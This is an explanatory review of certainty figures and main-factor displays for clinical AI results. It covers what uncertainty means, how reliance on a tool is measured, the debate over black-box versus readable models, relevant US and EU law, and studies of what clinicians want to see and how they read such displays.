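# Certainty and main-factor displays for AI results in clinical care

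## What do these displays show, and how would we know that they work?

Clinical AI tools take data about a patient and return a result, such as a risk of deterioration, a likely diagnosis or a suspicious area on a scan. Next to the result, many also show a figure for how certain it is, a short list of the factors that influenced it most, or a coloured overlay on the image (a heat map). A point-of-use display is information of this kind about one AI result, shown to the clinician when they are deciding about that patient. It is meant to help them judge whether to act on the result.

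Suppose a 70-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. The hospital's software scores every patient's risk of dying or moving to intensive care within the next 24 hours, and her score has risen to 30%. Depending on the version of the software, the nurse who opens her record might see only the 30%, the 30% with a range of 12% to 55%, or the 30% with five factors: the oxygen she is receiving, her breathing rate, her heart rate, her systolic blood pressure and her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues are short of oxygen. With the number alone, the nurse can only decide whether to act. With the range, the nurse can also see that the evidence behind the estimate is thin for patients like this one. With the list, the nurse can check the factors at the bedside. For example, if a colleague turned the oxygen up for the patient's walk to the bathroom and forgot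 to turn it down, the top factor means little about how ill the patient is.

The score comes from a predictive model, a procedure that turns known inputs into an estimate of something not yet known. Some models are simple enough to read. *MEWS++*, a paper on a machine-learning successor to the Modified Early Warning Score, describes the original as using systolic blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness. People usually set the scoring rules of such tools by hand, and a nurse can see which sign pushed a patient's score over the threshold. A machine-learning model has internal numbers in place of hand-written rules, and a computer adjusts them until the model's estimates fit the outcomes in past patients' records.

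Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, trained a model of this kind on 284,302 adult admissions in Chicago. It uses 55 features, including laboratory values and vital signs, from many points in a patient's stay to estimate the risk of death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The model is a deep neural network, which combines the readings through several layers of arithmetic. Anyone with access to it can print its internal numbers, but these need not correspond to anything a clinician would recognise. The effect of a heart rate of 110 depends on the patient's other readings, including earlier ones. Brown and colleagues count random forests and gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, among the models that clinicians find hard to interpret.

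The five-factor list is much less than a full explanation of the 30%, which would let a person follow and check the whole computation from inputs to output. The list is local, meaning it concerns one patient's prediction, and post hoc, meaning a separate method produces it after the model is finished. In Brown and colleagues' study, that method was a form of feature attribution, which scored every reading by how much it moved the prediction relative to a typical patient. The screen showed only the five features with the largest scores, in some cases with one or two more.

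General product documentation is a third kind of information, including the tool's intended use, the patients in the training data and how often the model was right in testing. It is the same for every patient. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, explain that a published accuracy figure can correct a user's mistaken idea of how often the AI is right overall, but a user who knows the overall accuracy can still follow the AI in the wrong cases. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, conclude that a display's cue therefore has to vary from case to case, because otherwise it gives users no reason to accept one result and override the next.

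### What "certainty" can mean

A clinician who reads "certainty: 70%" on a screen could take it in at least three ways, and they call for different responses.

The certainty on display may be the patient's predicted risk. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) give the example of a five-year risk of death of 0.3. At that risk, we would expect 30 of 100 people with the same characteristics to die within five years, but nobody can tell whether this patient will be among them. Even an exactly correct risk estimate therefore expresses uncertainty about the outcome.

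It may also be the chance that a yes-or-no answer is right. Suppose the ward's software raises an alert at any risk above 10%. The surgical patient, at 30%, sets it off. Read as a forecast that she will deteriorate, the alert has a 30% chance of being right. The man in the next bed has a risk of 2% and no alert, so the forecast that he will stay stable has a 98% chance of being right. The same model, working equally well, gives a figure that looks poor for her and excellent for him. Her alert may still be worth having, since a ward can reasonably put up with seven false alarms in ten to catch the other three patients early. (All this assumes that the model is calibrated: of 100 patients with a score of 30%, about 30 do deteriorate.)

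Finally, a display may show how uncertain the risk estimate itself is. A model trained on a different sample of patients would have given a somewhat different number, and an interval can express how different. Riley and colleagues show the output of CRASH, a tool for patients with head injuries, for a hypothetical 54-year-old. The risk of death or severe disability at six months is 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693, and every value in that interval is high. They also built a model of death after a heart attack from the records of only 500 people. For one patient it gave a risk of 0.24, with an interval from about 0.08 to 0.58, which runs from fairly low to very high. The same method applied to 40,830 people gave far more stable estimates.

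The range of 12% to 55% in the opening example is an interval of this kind. More training data narrows such an interval, but more data for the same inputs cannot turn a true risk of 30% into a yes or a no. Most clinical models, according to Riley and colleagues, give only the single estimate. Even a narrow interval can surround a wrong number if the model is badly calibrated for the hospital's patients.

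### Trust, acceptance and appropriate reliance

Trust is a clinician's attitude towards a system, whereas acceptance is the act of following a particular result. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, their word for following or overriding advice. A doctor who is short of time may follow a tool she distrusts, and a doctor who is confident in her own reading may overrule a tool she trusts.

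Researchers can measure acceptance in several ways, such as counting how often people change their first answer to match the AI's, or computing the weight of advice, which is the share of the distance between a person's first answer and the advice that they move after seeing it. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), both measures describe how people rely on AI, but it is harder to determine whether they were right to do so.

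Following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong is usually called appropriate reliance. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. One source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even against one's own judgement or the evidence. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance against the correctness of the advice, and argue that trust scores cannot replace such measures. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so most of this literature's findings about measurement come from people without special training in the task.

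Defining appropriate reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right makes it depend partly on luck. Two patients could have identical records and identical AI results, yet one result could later prove right and the other wrong. By this definition, a clinician who followed both relied appropriately on one and inappropriately on the other, although nothing distinguished them at the time. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) raises this objection and proposes calling reliance appropriate when the AI could be *expected* to do better than the person. That seems a fairer way to judge a clinician on a single case. Counting right and wrong decisions still works for comparing displays over many cases, because the luck evens out and a better policy for following advice produces more correct decisions.

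Guo and colleagues turn the expected-value idea into a measure. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer has the better expected payoff. R is this ideal decision-maker's score, and B is the real participants' score. Rm is the score of an ideal decision-maker who, when the two answers differ, must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. R − Rm is then the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and Rm − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. A display that only makes people more willing to agree with the AI can reduce the first loss, but to reduce the second it has to help them tell right advice from wrong.

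### One hundred cases

Clinicians may accept an AI's results more often with one display but make more correct decisions with another. In a small example, clinicians make a yes-or-no decision on 100 cases with the help of an AI that is right in 80 of them. With no display, they follow 80% of the right results and 60% of the wrong ones. Display A raises both rates to 90%. Display B also raises the first rate to 90% but lowers the second to 40%. A decision is correct when the clinician follows a right result or overrides a wrong one.

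| | No display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right results followed (of 80) | 64 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong results followed (of 20) | 12 | 18 | 8 |
| Results accepted | 76 | 90 | 80 |
| Wrong results overridden | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 74 | 84 |

Display A adds 14 accepted results, compared with 4 for Display B, but it adds only two correct decisions, compared with twelve. Only with Display B do the clinicians make more than the 80 correct decisions that the AI would have reached alone.

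Even the two extra correct decisions under Display A do not come from better judgement. A clinician who overrode the AI at random in one case out of ten would on average also get 74 right. Because the AI is usually right, agreeing with it more often, for whatever reason, raises the number of correct decisions. With an AI that was right in only 60 cases, the same shift in behaviour would cut correct decisions from 64 to 58. The shift helps only if the AI is right more than 75% of the time. The total also doesn't show which mistakes the clinicians make. Under Display A they override 8 fewer right results and accept 6 more wrong ones, and if those 6 are patients whose deterioration the AI missed, the display does more harm than good.

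Schoeffer and colleagues work out the general relation between acceptance of AI advice and final accuracy. If an AI is right in seven of ten cases and a person accepts seven of its results, final accuracy can be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%, depending only on which seven the person accepts. An acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of decision quality unless it is accompanied by separate rates for right and wrong advice.

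The pattern of Display A does occur, at least among lay people. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 adults to judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI whose accuracy the researchers had fixed at 75%. Some saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, each with a written reason. Participants accepted right advice more often with the fullest version than with the plainest (77.4% against 67.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Their accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%, still below the 75% they would have reached by always agreeing with the AI. The change on wrong advice across all the versions could have been due to chance, so the study does not establish that people got worse at spotting errors, but there was no sign that they got better.

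Studies of these displays may measure whether clinicians like a display, whether they accept more advice, or whether they make better decisions, so readers need to check which outcome a study measured. Brown and colleagues' study belongs in the first group, because it asked 39 nurses and physicians whether the factor lists had increased their trust in the model's predictions. The average answer was 0.54 on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), about halfway between neutral and "somewhat". All five patients in the study were at high risk, and an expert clinician had confirmed that they looked it, so the study could not test whether participants would catch a false alarm. Greater confidence does not show that people decide better either. In one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), showing people the AI's prediction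 improved their accuracy, while adding an explanation raised their confidence but did not improve their accuracy further.

### What a vignette study can show

To count right and wrong decisions, researchers need cases with a known answer. They commonly use vignette studies, in which clinicians decide on written or pictured cases instead of their own patients. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, ran one online with 259 physicians. They used 45 real cases of acute respiratory failure, a sudden failure of breathing that can have several causes at once. Several physicians established the diagnoses afterwards from the full charts. Each participant got the history, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray for nine patients, the first three without AI. On a set of diagnoses for which the model was nearly always wrong, participants'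 accuracy was 66% without AI and 56% when they saw the model's predictions.

A design like this is good at isolating the effect of a display. Researchers can assign displays at random, show everyone the same cases and include enough wrong advice to see how people respond to it. Doing this on a real ward could take months and put patients at risk. But the researchers also choose how much wrong advice to include. Jabbour and colleagues selected 28 of the model's 135 predictions and included at least one of these 28, which averaged 10% accuracy, in half of the AI-assisted cases. The ten-point drop is an estimate of the harm that bad predictions do when they appear, and the tool's net effect in a hospital would depend on how often they appear there.

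The participants also had no patient to examine, could not order another test or check again in an hour, and were not interrupted by a second alarm. They did not have months of working with the tool to learn which of its alerts are usually false alarms, and their choices did not affect any patient's health.

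## Must a result be fully explained before a clinician may rely on it?

The nurse on the surgical ward sees a 30% risk and five factors, but she cannot follow the computation behind them. Some philosophers and computer scientists think she needs to see how the tool produced the result before she acts on it. Others think good evidence of the tool's accuracy is enough.

The case for demanding an explanation starts from how doctors treat human advice. A doctor who consults a specialist can ask which finding decided the matter and whether the specialist took the patient's kidney disease into account. The answers help her catch mistakes, explain the advice to the patient, and account for her decision if the treatment goes badly. A neural network cannot answer such questions, and it may be relying on something unrelated to the disease. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High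 Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) describes how researchers noticed that their network was picking up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which refers to the type of X-ray machine. Staff tend to use portable machines for patients who are too ill to move, so the word can predict illness even though it isn't a medical finding. A network that depends on it could do well in tests at one hospital and badly at another.

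### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

A common reply is that medicine has never required a full explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have prescribed lithium as a mood stabiliser for decades although it is still uncertain why it helps. Convincing explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancers and more deaths than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

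On this view, proof that a tool works matters more than an explanation of why. If a black-box model (one whose workings people cannot follow) is more accurate, a hospital that insists on a simpler model it can explain will miss more diagnoses. Doctors' own judgements are also less open than the comparison with a specialist suggests. A specialist can nearly always give a reason afterwards, but that reason may not be what led her to the decision.

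Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, turn this reply into a theory of when belief in a result is justified. They call it computational reliabilism. A doctor may believe an AI's result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Ten correct doses in a row would not be enough, because an unreliable system can be lucky. The doctor needs grounds to expect that the next doses will be right too, and Durán and Jongsma list four kinds:

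- verification and validation, which compare the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data
- robustness analysis, which checks whether a result depends on some arbitrary feature of the model
- the record of successful and unsuccessful uses
- the judgement of experts.

None of these requires anyone to follow the computation. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that a separate explaining program could help anyone follow it. If such a program draws a heat map or a decision tree to show how a skin cancer model reached its diagnosis, the doctor has to trust that the picture represents the model correctly, and the program that drew it may be just as hard to inspect as the model. They still think transparency can add to the evidence of reliability, though it is never sufficient by itself.

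Clinicians can accept the same AI result and still disagree about what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Some physicians would give antibiotics at once. Others would wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the infection may never develop. Both groups can say they are putting safety first. A full explanation of the algorithm would not resolve their disagreement, which is about how to weigh overtreatment against undertreatment. Durán and Jongsma add that physicians already take responsibility for using machines such as MRI scanners whose workings they cannot fully explain.

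In their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of these arguments compelling but still see reasons for fear. They take up this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it. The phrase "most of the time" is also a problem, because a system can be reliable for adult inpatients in general but unreliable for patients two days after bowel surgery. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions. They cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM system for recommending cancer treatment, which was more reliable at one of two hospitals, in New York and Copenhagen, than at the other. Reliability can vary just as much between two patients on the same ward, and the nurse has to decide about an individual patient.

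### Explanations added afterwards

Many developers keep the black box and add an explanation of each result. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue against requiring this. They describe a second algorithm that fits a simple function to the black box's outputs, often only for cases similar to the one at hand. The explanation comes from this function, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced the black box's prediction. Clinicians who read these reasons can wrongly think they understand the model, which Babic and colleagues call "ersatz understanding".

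Rudin argues that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, nobody would need the model, because the explanation could make the predictions. An explanation that matches imperfectly is wrong for some patients, and the user cannot tell which. Even an explanation that matches the predictions well can use different inputs from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. According to Rudin, it may instead depend on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data.

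This objection applies less to the ward's factor list, because Brown and colleagues scored each reading by its effect on the model's own output rather than building a stand-in for the model. The list is still incomplete, because it does not show the nurse how the five readings combined. Babic and colleagues also warn that a tiny change in the input, such as altering a few pixels of an image, can produce a very different explanation.

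Another concern is accountability, because explanations may help less than people often assume in establishing what went wrong after a mistake. If the stated reasons only approximate the real ones, an investigator who starts from them may look in the wrong place. A modern system can also have several black-box components, each with its own partial explanation.

Some researchers think that this criticism goes too far. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) revisits the doubts about the reliability of these methods and defends a place for them. Even Babic and colleagues accept that researchers can use approximate explanations to form hypotheses or to improve a system. A developer who sees "portable" at the top of the list for a hundred X-rays has good reason to investigate and can run tests, and it matters little if some of the explanations are wrong.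 The nurse has only one patient's list and usually no time to test it. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) describes the problem she faces: an explanation can persuade people yet give them little evidence that the prediction is dependable.

### Models that people can read from the start

Rudin proposes building models that need no separate explanation for high-stakes settings, instead of explaining black boxes. The form of a readable model depends on the field. It might be a short list of if-then rules, a table of points or, for images, a model that compares the case with known examples. The model itself is the explanation, so the explanation cannot misdescribe the computation. This also avoids Durán and Jongsma's objection, since there is no second program to trust.

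Rudin disputes that interpretable models are usually less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or blood pressure, she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well. On data from one Florida county, a model with three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Using an interpretable model can even improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%, but interpreting the results helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions.

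A simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. Rudin gives the example of people entering 130 items by hand and getting 1% of them wrong. At that rate, only about 27% of forms (0.99^130) would be free of errors.

Babic and colleagues agree with much of this where a tool predicts from relatively few items in a patient's record. They disagree about images and genetic sequences, where each case has an enormous number of inputs and requiring every model to be readable would mean giving up deep learning. Rudin replies that developers can build some forms of readability into image models without losing accuracy, and that she has yet to meet a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box. She concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to build. Her evidence is much stronger for tables of measurements than for scans, so her argument applies better to a ward's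 risk score than to a tool that reads mammograms.

Her policy proposals take account of this. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. A weaker version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives are. The weaker rule seems hard to object to, even for someone who puts accuracy first, because it would show hospitals how much accuracy, if any, the black box adds.

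The two sides draw opposite lessons from a model of death from pneumonia. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicted these deaths more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked patients with asthma as lower risk than others. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept them alive. A hospital that used the ranking to decide whom to send home would have endangered them. Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate models in which they could see the weight for asthma and correct it.

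Defenders of black boxes answer that the network correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use that prediction for a different purpose. A readable model trained on the same records would contain the same association, and a reader could mistake it for evidence that asthma protects people. But anyone who knows about asthma can spot the problem in the readable model before the tool reaches a patient. A clinical trial might have found it too, possibly after the tool had sent some asthmatic patients home.

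Accuracy is also only one of the aims. Babic and colleagues imagine a system that predicts kidney damage in order to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would accept a less accurate but readable model in that case, because patients competing for a scarce treatment have a claim to know the rules in advance. But they would choose the more accurate black box for a network that detects abnormal heart rhythms from electrocardiograms.

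### Is an AI result like a drug?

Babic and colleagues compare medical AI to an approved drug. Many physicians know little about the trials behind a prescription drug, but they have good reason to trust it because they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts have scrutinised it.

The comparison with drugs assumes evidence that AI tools often lack. Babic and colleagues report that, up to 2021, most AI devices had reached the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. Babic and colleagues want regulators to demand more trials in which the intended users work with the tool, at least for higher-risk devices. A drug's composition also stays the same from one hospital to the next, while a model's accuracy can fall when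 a hospital buys new X-ray equipment.

Suppose the ward does have a good trial, which found fewer deaths where nurses had the deterioration score. That is a reason for the hospital to buy the software and for the nurse to take its scores seriously. But the trial's result is an average over many patients, including those with false alarms. An average is often enough for a drug. If ten in 100 patients die without a drug and eight in 100 die with it, and nothing distinguishes the two who benefit, the doctor should offer it to all 100. An AI result would be similar if the nurse's job were to follow every alert. But hospitals expect her to override the wrong alerts, and the average does not help her find them.

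The gap is easier to see with a tool that answers yes or no. A validation study gives P(right), the share of all its answers that are right. The clinician needs P(right | *x*, *k*), the chance that this answer is right given the patient's data *x* and whatever else the clinician knows, *k*. (The vertical bar means "given".)

A certainty figure closes part of the gap. Suppose the tool is right in 90 of 100 cases. It shows 95% certainty in 80 cases, of which 76 are right, and 70% in the other 20, of which 14 are right. A clinician who double-checks only the 20 less certain answers will review six of the tool's ten errors. But the 70% is still an average over a group, and it does not reflect *k*. The displayed figure does not change if she has just learned that the laboratory mixed up two blood samples.

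A factor list does not give a probability. For a patient with a fast pulse, pulse may top the list whether the alert is true or false, so a plausible list is weak evidence that the alert is right. The list can, however, help the nurse take *k* into account, such as her knowledge that a colleague left the patient's oxygen turned up.

The nurse still has to work out how much lower the risk should be. Rudin argues that black boxes make this particularly difficult, because people cannot tell how far a fact from outside the model should move its estimate. The nurse could correct a points score by subtracting the points for oxygen, but she would need to run a neural network again with the corrected reading. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users ask for a model's output with different inputs or additional data. If the risk fell from 30% to 14%, the nurse would have a usable answer without understanding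 the network any better.

Running the model again does not help with something it has no input for. Suppose the patient's wound has begun to leak, and the wound is not among the five factors shown. The nurse cannot tell from the list whether the model has no input for wounds or ranked the wound sixth. She needs the full list of inputs, which belongs in the general documentation. Rudin notes the same problem with COMPAS, which is used in court. It does not account for the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know that they have to allow for this themselves.

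The list can also mislead a nurse who treats it as advice about what to change. In one model of hospital readmission, a negative cocaine test was associated with a higher risk, which is obviously no reason for the patient to take cocaine. The mistake is easier to make with a fast heart rate, but slowing the heart with a drug might do nothing about the infection or bleeding that is causing it.

A clinician can therefore use a certainty figure to choose which results to check, and a factor list can help her check them if she knows something relevant. Neither display fully explains a result, but these uses don't require a full explanation.

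### What the law requires

In the United States, whether software counts as a medical device depends partly on whether a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The FDA's current guidance on this exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), came out in January 2026 after criticism of the 2022 version. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the criteria. The software has to work with medical information and support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The statute does not exempt software that analyses medical images, so a tool that draws heat maps on X-rays cannot qualify.

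The last criterion, which matters most here, is that the software must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them (statute quoted in FDA, 2026). According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling identify the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developer built and validated the algorithm. That information is the same for every patient, but Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should also give the clinician relevant information about the individual patient, along with other things known and unknown that bear on the recommendation.

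These summaries mention neither a certainty figure nor a ranked list of factors. A developer could presumably meet the last point by showing the patient's readings and marking a missing blood test. A certainty figure alone would meet the criterion poorly, because it indicates how far to trust a recommendation but not the basis for it. A factor list comes closer, but if it is wrong about what drove the result, the clinician is reviewing the wrong basis.

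According to the National Law Review, the guidance also removed most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically lost the exemption, though at least one such passage remains. The FDA will now consider time pressure and the degree of automation when it judges whether a clinician can really review the basis for a recommendation. A score that predicts deterioration within 24 hours could have trouble meeting this condition, however good its factor list is. In another change, the FDA will not enforce device requirements for certain software that gives a single clinically appropriate recommendation, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy.

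Software that fails the criteria can still reach the market as a regulated device. Many of the AI devices the FDA had authorised by 2021 were black boxes, according to Babic and colleagues. US device law therefore doesn't make a full explanation a condition of use. Some software can avoid device regulation by being open to review.

A separate US rule, HTI-1, requires developers of certified electronic health record software to give users information about the predictive tools they supply, such as the intended use, training data and validation results. This information describes the tool as a whole, so the rule does not require a certainty figure or a list of factors for each patient. In December 2025 the US health department proposed removing the requirement.

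In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based *solely* on automated processing that significantly affect a person. This restriction generally does not apply when a nurse uses her own judgment to decide how to respond to an alert. Rudin points out that where the regulation calls for an explanation, it is unclear whether the explanation has to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

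The EU's AI Act classes AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe any features that help to explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing the system understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias and override a result. A manufacturer might use a certainty figure or a factor list to meet these duties, but neither article requires one for each patient. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028.

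Article 86 comes closest to requiring disclosure of factors. It gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This explanation is for the patient after the decision, not for the clinician making it. The right covers only the uses in a separate list in the Act. That list includes the triage of emergency patients, but not diagnostic tools that are high-risk only because they are medical devices.

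## What do clinicians ask to see?

The law leaves developers much choice about what to show next to an AI tool's result, and an obvious way to choose is to ask the people who will use it. In an early study, *What Clinicians Want* (2019), Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, before the hospital had started using such tools.

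The researchers asked each clinician to imagine an AI result that conflicted with their own assessment. In the intensive care scenario, an alarm warned of an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient who had not seemed in danger. In the emergency department scenario, software ranked a patient who looked well as high-risk. The clinicians wanted to know which measurements had driven the result. They could then compare these with the basis for their own assessment and decide whether to go back to the bedside, order a test or intervene. They also expected to have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients.

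The clinicians also asked for a certainty figure, because good overall accuracy gave them too little information about the patient in front of them. Some suggested that the software should report only results with very high certainty, since they already had too many alarms. The clinicians would accept a model that made mistakes if they could see why, for example because it lacked part of the patient's history.

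The clinicians who gave these answers already knew about machine learning, and the researchers had suggested several of the ideas to them. They asked the clinicians whether knowing the model's confidence would change their reaction, and whether they would find the most influential measurements helpful. It is easy to say yes to more information when doing so has no downside. Still, the clinicians thought that examples of similar patients would be little use in an emergency, though they could help with a difficult diagnosis.

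Clinicians who want an explanation may also have trouble using it. In *A Clinical Decision Support System for the Prediction of Quality of Life in ALS*, Antoniadi, Galvin and colleagues (2022) showed a prototype to staff at a Dublin clinic for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement. Seven of the eight people who replied said they would not use a tool that gave no explanations. But the survey also found uncertainty about how to read the prototype's explanation, a chart of how three inputs raised or lowered the risk. The researchers replaced it with a simpler bar chart and added sentences describing each input's effect.

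### Scores, what-ifs and rules

A list of scored factors is only one way to explain a result. Brown and colleagues compared three, using the model of deterioration on hospital wards. For one of their patients, the explanations looked like this:

- In the attribution explanation, the oxygen setting 25.8 hours after admission scored 4.5 standard deviations above the average reading, which is an extreme value.
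- The counterfactual explanation showed what would have to be different for the result to change. With a lower heart rate, a lower breathing rate, less oxygen and a higher systolic blood pressure, the patient would have dropped out of the top 5% of risk. The software finds such a combination by borrowing values from other patients' records and replacing as few features as it can.
- The rule-based explanation gave conditions that were enough to keep the patient in the top 5%. Lactate was above 1.4 at 20.4 hours. At 25.8 hours, oxygen was above 21% (roughly the share in ordinary air), breathing rate above 20 and heart rate above 92. As long as all four conditions held, changes to the other readings were unlikely to alter the result.

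The participants were 21 nurses, 17 physicians and one person who gave no role. For each of five patients, they first ranked the five features they thought pointed most strongly to high risk. They then saw the three explanations in random order. After each one, they could change their ranking, and they rated statements about the explanation on the −2 to +2 agreement scale.

| Average response per explanation | Attribution | Counterfactual | Rule-based |
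|---|---|---|---|
| It increased my trust in the prediction | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| It increased my understanding of the model | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| I understood the explanation | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Number of features re-ranked | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

Attributions came first on all four measures, but their lead was small. After adjustment for the order of the explanations and differences between participants, it was about 0.2 points on each of the three ratings, where one point separates "neutral" from "somewhat agree". When participants rated each type again at the end, the differences in trust and understanding could have been due to chance. The design may also have favoured attributions. They showed 5.6 features on average, compared with 3.8 for each of the other types, and a list of scores naturally helps someone who has to rank five features.

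Nurses and physicians differed in how important they thought explanations were. Physicians' average rating rose from 1.50 before the cases to 1.89 afterwards, while nurses' stayed at 1.0. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses follow set protocols more often, so an explanation is less likely to change what they do. The two groups did not differ significantly in trust, understanding or re-ranking.

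Nearly half of the participants (18 of 39) wanted to see several types together. Fifteen of those 18 included counterfactuals in their preferred combination, even though most of the written comments about counterfactuals were negative. Thirty of the 39 participants preferred the few most important factors to a complete list.

All five patients were at high risk, so this study cannot show whether the higher trust was appropriate. A display that raised trust in correct and false warnings alike would have scored just as well. The re-ranking shows that participants changed their minds about which readings mattered, but without a correct ranking for comparison, it cannot show whether their new rankings were better.

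### What clinicians like about a chart

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) asked 15 German professionals, mostly cardiologists, to compare the same three types of explanation for one patient with heart failure. Their prototype used seven blood values to estimate the risk of decompensation, a worsening in which the heart can no longer meet the body's needs. The attributions came from SHAP, a widely used method that divides a prediction among its inputs.

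Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first. They could take in its coloured bars at a glance, and ten said it matched their own view of the case. For example, one cardiologist would also have looked first at NT-proBNP, a substance in the blood that rises when the heart is under strain.

Seven participants were confused by some part of the chart, such as its labels and units. SHAP bars show how much each factor contributes to the prediction, whereas clinicians are used to seeing blood results in laboratory units. A brief explanation usually resolved the confusion. Participants also asked for normal ranges and trends over time, because a steep rise can matter more than a single value. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but a tenfold increase would be a reason to phone the patient immediately.

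The counterfactuals caused more serious misunderstandings. Six people mistook the three alternative scenarios for a series of measurements over time. Some participants saw them as a guide to treatment, which worried others. In one scenario, the risk was lower because haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, was higher, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt an inappropriate transfusion. The rule used only two blood values to place the patient's risk between 67% and 100%. Ten participants found it too simple or already obvious, though some thought it could suit a family doctor or a discharge letter.

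The interviewers also asked what each explanation conveyed about the accuracy of the prediction. Nine participants answered favourably about the SHAP chart, although SHAP charts contain no information about accuracy. The underlying model was based on only 173 observations, and Haas and colleagues themselves considered it unfit for clinical use. The chart made the model's prediction seem more dependable because it was clear and matched the cardiologists' expectations.

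### Trust and agreement

Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, watched five psychologists try out a model at a Danish online clinic, where they screen people who apply for therapy. The model suggested one of four treatments for each of four invented patients. For every treatment, the screen showed a violin plot, a rounded shape whose position gave the probability and whose width gave the uncertainty. The factors for and against the suggestion appeared below. The psychologists often mixed up the words "confidence" and "uncertainty", but they read the shapes correctly.

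In one case, several psychologists had overlooked a man's "yes" to a question about phobias. He was afraid of bridges and heights, but his total scores on all the questionnaires were low. The psychologists noticed the answer because the model's explanation listed it near the top, and they could check it in his record straight away. This is a better use of a factor list than simply judging whether the list seems plausible.

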